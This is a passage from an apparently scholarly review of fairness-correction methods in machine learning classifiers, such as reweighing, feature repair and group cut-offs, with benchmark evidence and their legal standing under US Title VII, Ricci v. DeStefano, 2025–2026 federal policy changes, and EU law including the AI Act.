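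The disparate-impact remover cannot equalise yes-or-no columns, so a classifier can still infer a person's sex from the family-relationship columns. A benchmark that keeps these columns tests a different procedure from the one in the original paper, and its results reflect a typical software pipeline more than the repair itself.

Most of the benchmarks also share code. Chen and colleagues took 15 of their 17 methods from AIF360, and the FairPrep frameworks and Angelozzi and Arcolezi's experiments also build on it. When several benchmarks agree about a method, the agreement may come from their shared implementation. Schelter and colleagues found that AIF360 prepared features before splitting the data into training and test sets, which could leak information about the test records into training.

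The available software also determines which methods get tested. AIF360's standard set contains reweighing, the disparate-impact remover, the prejudice remover and learned fair representations. The large benchmarks leave out massaging, preferential sampling, leaf relabelling and the naive Bayes models because that set lacks them. Their absence doesn't show that they work badly, and preferential sampling did better than reweighing in the smaller tests that included both.

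### Separate cut-offs as the standard to beat

Many papers report that a new method beats post-processing. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that two mistakes in the comparison explain these results. Post-processing usually has to equalise error rates exactly, while the other methods may leave a small difference, and the other methods often start from a better underlying model.

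They corrected the first mistake with a linear program that finds the best group cut-offs for any permitted difference in error rates. To correct the second, they devised "unprocessing", which removes the fairness correction from a model. Suppose an ordinary model has 81% accuracy and a 20-point difference in error rates, while a fair method has 79% and 3 points, which makes the two hard to compare. Unprocessing keeps the fair method's scores but sets the group cut-offs to give the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. If that accuracy is only 80%, the ordinary model has the better scores, and moving its cut-offs until the difference is 3 points should do at least as well as the fair method.

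Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models. Their main experiments used five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, each with 0.6 to 2.3 million people and four racial groups. For each task they trained 1,000 models, with 50 random settings for each of 20 combinations of method and classifier. The methods included learned fair representations and the repeated reweighting of Agarwal and colleagues. Cruz and Hardt then picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, which resets the group cut-offs to maximize accuracy without regard to fairness. They adjusted only this model's group cut-offs, and it was at least as accurate as every other model at every level of fairness. Learned fair representations could reach small differences in error rates, but lost a lot of accuracy. Repeated reweighting took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

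This is the strongest result in the benchmark literature because it rests on large datasets and a thorough search of settings. However, Cruz and Hardt tested neither ordinary reweighing nor the disparate-impact remover, and they measured equalised odds, whereas the early methods aim at equal selection rates. The conclusion probably carries over, since group cut-offs are also theoretically optimal for equal selection rates when the probabilities are accurate. But Cruz and Hardt let the classifier use S for every decision. Reweighing and the covariance constraint do not need S at that stage, so their users would need a comparison in which no method uses S to make decisions. Cruz and Hardt also leave images and text to future work.

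### Predicting who will leave treatment

Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, compared reweighing with group cut-offs on 366,825 episodes of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction in the United States. They predicted which patients would drop out early, so that clinics could offer them extra support. A positive prediction means the model expects the patient to drop out.

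About 60% of the Black patients and 53% of the white patients dropped out. The models exaggerated this difference. Among patients who did not drop out, they wrongly flagged a far larger share of the Black patients than of the white patients. The table shows this difference in false positive rates, in percentage points.

| Classifier | No correction | Reweighing | Repeated reweighting | Group cut-offs |
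|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 29.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Random forest | 25.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Gradient boosting | 26.8 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Neural network | 28.3 | 4.3 | not tested | 19.9 |

Reweighing removed most of the difference for all four classifiers, although its formula ignores error rates. The effect is surprisingly large given that the weights imply cut-offs of about 56% for Black patients and 49% for white patients, close to the usual 50%. This is probably because the models separated the outcomes poorly. Even the best model ranked a patient who dropped out above one who stayed only 69% of the time. When many predicted probabilities are close to 50%, a small shift in the cut-off changes many predictions.

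Separate cut-offs for each group did best for three classifiers but failed for the neural network. Wang and colleagues think the network's probabilities were too close to 0 and 1 for changing the cut-offs to matter. This explanation is not wholly convincing, because post-processing can equalise error rates for any set of scores by making some decisions at random. The software may also have mishandled the network's output.

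Reweighing narrowed the racial gap less than two other methods in a second task, predicting which patients would stay for more than 180 days. With gradient boosting and no correction, the true positive rate of the lower-scoring racial group was 56% of the other group's. This ratio rose to 80% with reweighing, 98% with repeated reweighting and 99% with separate cut-offs for each group.

The corrections often narrowed the gaps by making predictions worse for some patients. Group cut-offs, for instance, lowered the false positive rate for Black patients and raised it for white patients, and in some cases raised it for both. Ionescu and colleagues found a similar shift of errors between groups when they simulated reweighing. Clinics would have to decide whether reducing unnecessary offers of support to one group justifies increasing them for another.

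### The objections to Census Income

*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* covers 341 publications, but most of this literature relies on a handful of datasets. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that found 90% of fairness papers use three or fewer. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) lists the studies that use Census Income, including the original papers on reweighing, the adapted naive Bayes models, discrimination-aware trees, the disparate-impact remover and the covariance constraint. Researchers may therefore have favoured methods that happen to suit this one dataset.

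The Adult data come from 1994, and predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 has no practical use. *Retiring Adult* (2021) objects in particular to that threshold, which strongly affects how unfair a classifier appears. It falls near the 69th percentile of men's incomes and the 89th percentile of women's. A lower threshold would change the ratio between the shares of women and men above it.

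*Retiring Adult* offers replacement datasets from the American Community Survey, which both Han and colleagues and Cruz and Hardt use. In Han and colleagues' version of the income task, 41% of people are high earners, compared with 25% in Census Income. An ordinary classifier's selection-rate ratio for men and women is 0.79 on the newer data and 0.33 on the older, so a method that has to raise the ratio to 0.8 needs only a slight change on the newer data but a large one on the older.

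Studies use different versions of the Adult dataset. Kamiran and Calders used 48,842 records, Chen and colleagues 45,222, Angelozzi and Arcolezi 47,621, and Friedler and colleagues 30,162. Han and colleagues found that the accuracy reported across five papers differed by 17 points for Census Income and by 9 for German Credit. Different definitions of accuracy may explain part of this, because Feldman and colleagues reported one minus the balanced error rate instead of ordinary accuracy.

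### Accuracy measured on biased labels

Replacing Census Income does not solve the problem of biased labels. The labels in COMPAS are based on rearrests, which depend partly on policing. In the *Ricci* data, the label is positive if a firefighter scored at least 70 on the combined exam, so a perfectly accurate classifier would reproduce the rule that was in dispute.

Simulation can avoid this because the researcher knows how the bias arose. In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025) simulated loan applicants from a privileged group and a protected group. The privileged group tended to have more wealth and was more likely to have a job, a car and a house. In some scenarios the lender also raised the scores of the privileged group and lowered those of the protected group by the same percentage. At 50%, a score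 of 60 would become 90 for a privileged applicant and 30 for a protected one. The researchers combined four levels of this prejudice with four population mixes, giving 16 scenarios.

When all the data was available at once, Agarwal and colleagues' method, set to demographic parity, was the fairest in all 16 scenarios. Reweighing came second in nine, but it reduced predictive performance in every scenario and left noticeable gaps. When the data arrived in small batches, reweighing was fairer than no correction in most scenarios but never came first or second. AIF360's version of reweighing needs the counts for the whole dataset in advance, so Inácio and colleagues wrote one that updates the weights as records arrive.

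Hand-chosen weights of 1.5 for everyone in the protected group and 0.5 for everyone in the privileged group never ranked first or second for fairness on the full data. This is because giving every record in a group the same weight doesn't change the group's share of positive labels, so the gap between the groups in the training data stays the same.

Inácio and colleagues measured performance against the prejudiced lender's loan decisions, which rewarded classifiers for reproducing the 50% penalty on the protected group. The simulation contained the applicants' scores before the penalty, so the study could instead have measured how well each method recovered the decisions an unprejudiced lender would have made.

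## Using the protected attribute: legal limits

All the early methods need people's protected attribute (S) for training, and the disparate-impact remover and the adjusted naive Bayes models also need it for each new applicant. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers both disparate treatment and unjustified disparate impact. An employer whose model selects few black applicants may therefore break the law either by leaving the model unchanged or by using race to correct it.

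### The New Haven firefighters

The leading case on this conflict is the Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the source of the firefighter data in several of the experiments. In New Haven, Connecticut, 118 firefighters took exams in 2003 for promotion to lieutenant or captain.

| Exam | White candidates who passed | Black candidates who passed | Hispanic candidates who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
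| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

Minority pass rates were 0.34 to 0.59 times the white rate, far below the four-fifths threshold. The city had to fill each vacancy from the top three scorers, and all ten candidates in line for the eight lieutenant posts were white. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it did not. The city threw the results out, and white and Hispanic firefighters who would probably have been promoted then sued.

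The Court ruled for them by five votes to four. The city had rejected the results because the higher scorers were white, so its decision was based on race. An employer may make such a decision to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. Low ratios alone do not meet that standard. The city would have been liable only if the exams were unrelated to the job, or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact.

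The evidence supported the exams. The consultants who wrote them had interviewed officers and ridden with them on duty, and two thirds of the oral examiners came from minorities. The city pointed out that weighting the written and oral parts differently would have let it consider black candidates, but it had no evidence that the new weighting would be equally valid.

Feldman and colleagues observe that *Ricci* creates a "circularity that any repair to disparate impact needs to address", and that their own repair resembles selection practices under recent legal scrutiny. If New Haven had repaired the lieutenant scores, the best black candidate and the best white candidate would have received the same score, whatever their marks. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion,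 sex or national origin. The Court relied on this ban when it rejected another of the city's proposals, a looser reading of the rule that limited promotions to the highest scorers.

### Hiding the attribute at prediction time

Reweighing and the covariance constraint use S only in training, so the trained model applies one rule to everybody. Lipton and colleagues call such methods disparate learning processes. They accept that these methods fit *Ricci* in one respect, because the employer designs a fair test in advance and does not discard results afterwards. They cite the law professor Pauline Kim, who argued in 2017 that *Ricci* concerned an employer that had acted against identifiable people because of their race, and that it leaves employers free to revise an algorithm for future use.

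Lipton and colleagues doubt that hiding S achieves much. Suppose the features determine S completely, so that S = g(X) for some function g. Any rule f(X, S) that treats men and women differently can then be written as f(X, g(X)), which doesn't use the S column. A flexible enough learner that must equalise selection rates will find such a rule, because it is the most accurate one available. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a rule should be as legally suspect as open use of S. They also point out that a firm could improve its results by adding features that predict sex and have nothing to do with the job.

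If the features only partly reveal S, the method favours people who resemble the deprived group, as it favoured long-haired applicants in the hiring simulation. Lipton and colleagues repeated the test on about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates. To imitate past prejudice, they relabelled a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. They trained a model on half the records and tested it on the other half.

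The features predicted sex poorly. A model using them ranked a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man only 59% of the time. Even so, the constraint turned 43 acceptances into rejections, including those of five women whose records looked typical of men. It raised the selection-rate ratio from 0.71 to 0.78, the highest it could reach. Separate cut-offs for men and women gave the same ratio at the same accuracy, and raised it to about 1 with a further accuracy loss of less than one percentage point.

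They then compared the two approaches on five public datasets. S is sex in the first two rows and marital status in the others. The last column gives the ratio that separate cut-offs produce at the same accuracy as the constrained model.

| Prediction | Ordinary model | Covariance constraint | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Credit card default | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
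| Response to bank marketing | 0.82 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Employee leaves | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Customer leaves | 0.49 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

One method's weakness explains part of the difference. On the credit data, the constraint lowered accuracy from 82% to 74% without improving the ratio. But the accuracy advantage that Lipton and colleagues proved for group cut-offs holds against any method that does not use S at prediction time.

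Openly using a different cut-off for each group has other advantages. It keeps the order of people within each group, and the analyst can set the cut-offs so that nobody in the deprived group loses a place. The underlying probabilities also keep their meaning, whereas a constraint distorts them. But Title VII bars different cut-offs by race or sex for employment tests. The most accurate correction is therefore the hardest to defend in hiring. The correction with the better legal argument may turn down a qualified woman because her record looks like a man's.

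Lipton and colleagues distinguish between a model taking S as an input, which is a technical property, and disparate treatment, which is a legal wrong. An employer may intend to discriminate even if its model does not use S, and scholars disagree on whether every use of S to favour a disadvantaged group is unlawful.

### Federal policy since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (Federal Register, 2025). The order directed agencies to give enforcement a low priority. It also pushed them to ask courts to lift existing settlements and injunctions, according to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order*. The National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* adds that the attorney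 general was to examine whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact.

In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its regulations under Title VI, the section of the Civil Rights Act that covers organisations receiving federal money. Congress had never written disparate impact into that section, although it did so for employment in 1991.

The chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) then asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, whether the disparate-impact provisions in employment law were constitutional as the agency applied them. In June, the office answered in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they were not. It argued that liability for unequal results alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits, and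 it named the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

The office kept disparate impact only as a way of exposing probable intentional discrimination, with three limits:

- The employer needs to show only that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements count as job-related from the start.
- The person suing must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity.
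- That person must also prove that an alternative would reduce the disparity and work equally well. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

The office holds that even a neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance, because it harms members of the group whose share falls. On that view, an employer who reweighs records to raise the selection rate of black applicants discriminates against white applicants, even though the model never sees anyone's race. The office states this more firmly than its sources support. It cites a 2026 voting-rights ruling and a dissent by Justice Alito in a school admissions case. Both cases concerned public bodies, and a dissent is not binding.

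The EEOC has since rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, effective 6 July 2026. The guidelines had allowed employers to take race or sex into account after finding an actual or likely disparate impact. Employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). On 31 July the Office of Personnel Management removed references to the 1978 Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring regulations (NT Lakis, *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*). In October the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026).

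Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency had sent a proposal to rescind the 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, to the White House for review. The EEOC's published timetable set the final decision for November 2026 and the effective date for January 2027. The National Law Review notes that the change would not affect how other agencies interpret the guidelines.

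### What remains in force

The 1991 statute still makes unjustified disparate impact unlawful in employment, and only Congress or the courts can change that. The plaintiff identifies a practice that causes a disparity, the employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the plaintiff can still win by pointing to an alternative that the employer refused to adopt. The four-fifths rule was only a guide to the first step, so a court can still consider a selection-rate ratio of 0.5, or a test of statistical significance, after the EEOC withdraws the rule.

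The June opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor legislation, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Private and state-law claims remain, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Some local rules depend on the ratio of different groups' selection rates. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish it. The Office of Legal Counsel also left age discrimination out of its opinion, because the Constitution does not treat age like race.

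Former leaders of the EEOC and other agencies have contested the opinion. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they object that the office relies heavily on a separate opinion in *Ricci* that Justice Scalia wrote alone, and ignores how the majority reconciled the two parts of Title VII. The objection is strong, because the "strong basis in evidence" test makes sense only if employers can be liable for disparate impact. But the majority left open whether the test satisfies the Constitution, so the present Court could still agree with the office.

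The Supreme Court decisions that allowed some voluntary affirmative action, *Weber* (1979) and *Johnson* (1987), also survive the withdrawal of the guidelines, according to J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026). The Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later rulings have weakened them. It also cites *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), which held that members of a majority group do not need extra evidence to bring a discrimination claim. A white or male applicant who loses a place because of a fairness correction can therefore sue under the same standard as anyone else.

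### Reweighing or repairing in an American firm

Reweighing is easier to defend legally. An employer can do it before the model scores any applicant, it applies one rule to everyone, and nobody loses a result they have already earned. On Kim's reading, these features distinguish it from New Haven's decision. But an employer that chooses its weights to reach a target ratio creates a record that it wanted a particular racial balance, and an official EEOC opinion now treats this as discrimination.

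The firm's position is stronger if it can show that the old labels were wrong, for example because managers in one office rejected women who met the written criteria. The weights then correct a known error in the data. Kamiran and Calders' formula, however, closes the whole gap in the records, including any part explained by legitimate differences between the groups. The local versions of massaging and sampling leave that part alone, so they are easier to justify, although they also use S.

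An applicant suing an employer can also present a reweighed model as the alternative that the employer refused, if the model narrows the gap between groups with no loss of accuracy. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, a small but arguable loss of accuracy would be enough to defeat that claim, and most corrections reduce accuracy somewhat when it is measured against the recorded labels.

Repairing features is much harder to defend in hiring. The firm must ask for each applicant's race or sex and then change that person's values according to the answer. If the feature is a test score, this falls under the 1991 ban. For other features, such as years of experience, it still treats two people with the same record differently. Ranking applicants within their school, as Feldman and colleagues suggest, avoids asking about race, but a firm that groups by school because of the effect on racial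 balance faces the same objection about purpose as it would with reweighing.

### The European Union

European law has the same two concepts under other names. Its equality directives forbid direct discrimination and also indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can justify such a rule by showing that it has a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. The directives set no numerical threshold like four-fifths, so a ratio alone, whether 0.75 or 0.85, neither establishes indirect discrimination nor rules it out.

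EU law allows "positive action" for disadvantaged groups within limits. In *Kalanke* (1995), the European Court of Justice ruled against a Bremen law that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer still had to consider each candidate individually. A repair that shifts every woman's score by formula resembles the Bremen law. Reweighing resembles it less because the model's predictions don't favor anyone for her sex as such, although a court could still examine the purpose of the weights.

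A European firm also needs permission to hold the data. The General Data Protection Regulation bans most processing of special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so a firm that reweighs by sex needs only an ordinary legal basis for using the data, while one that reweighs by ethnicity needs an exception to the ban.

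Article 10 of the EU's AI Act (2024) allows developers of high-risk systems, which include most recruitment and credit-scoring tools, to process special categories of personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, not share it with other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

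These conditions suit reweighing because the developer needs ethnicity only once per training run, to calculate four weights, and can then discard it. With feature repair, the firm using the system would have to ask every applicant's ethnicity for as long as the system ran, which fits the conditions badly because the permission in Article 10 is for the developer.

The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. It also proposed extending the permission to developers and users of other AI systems. The start date and the scope of the permission depend on that amendment, so a firm should check the current text before collecting data on anyone's ethnicity.
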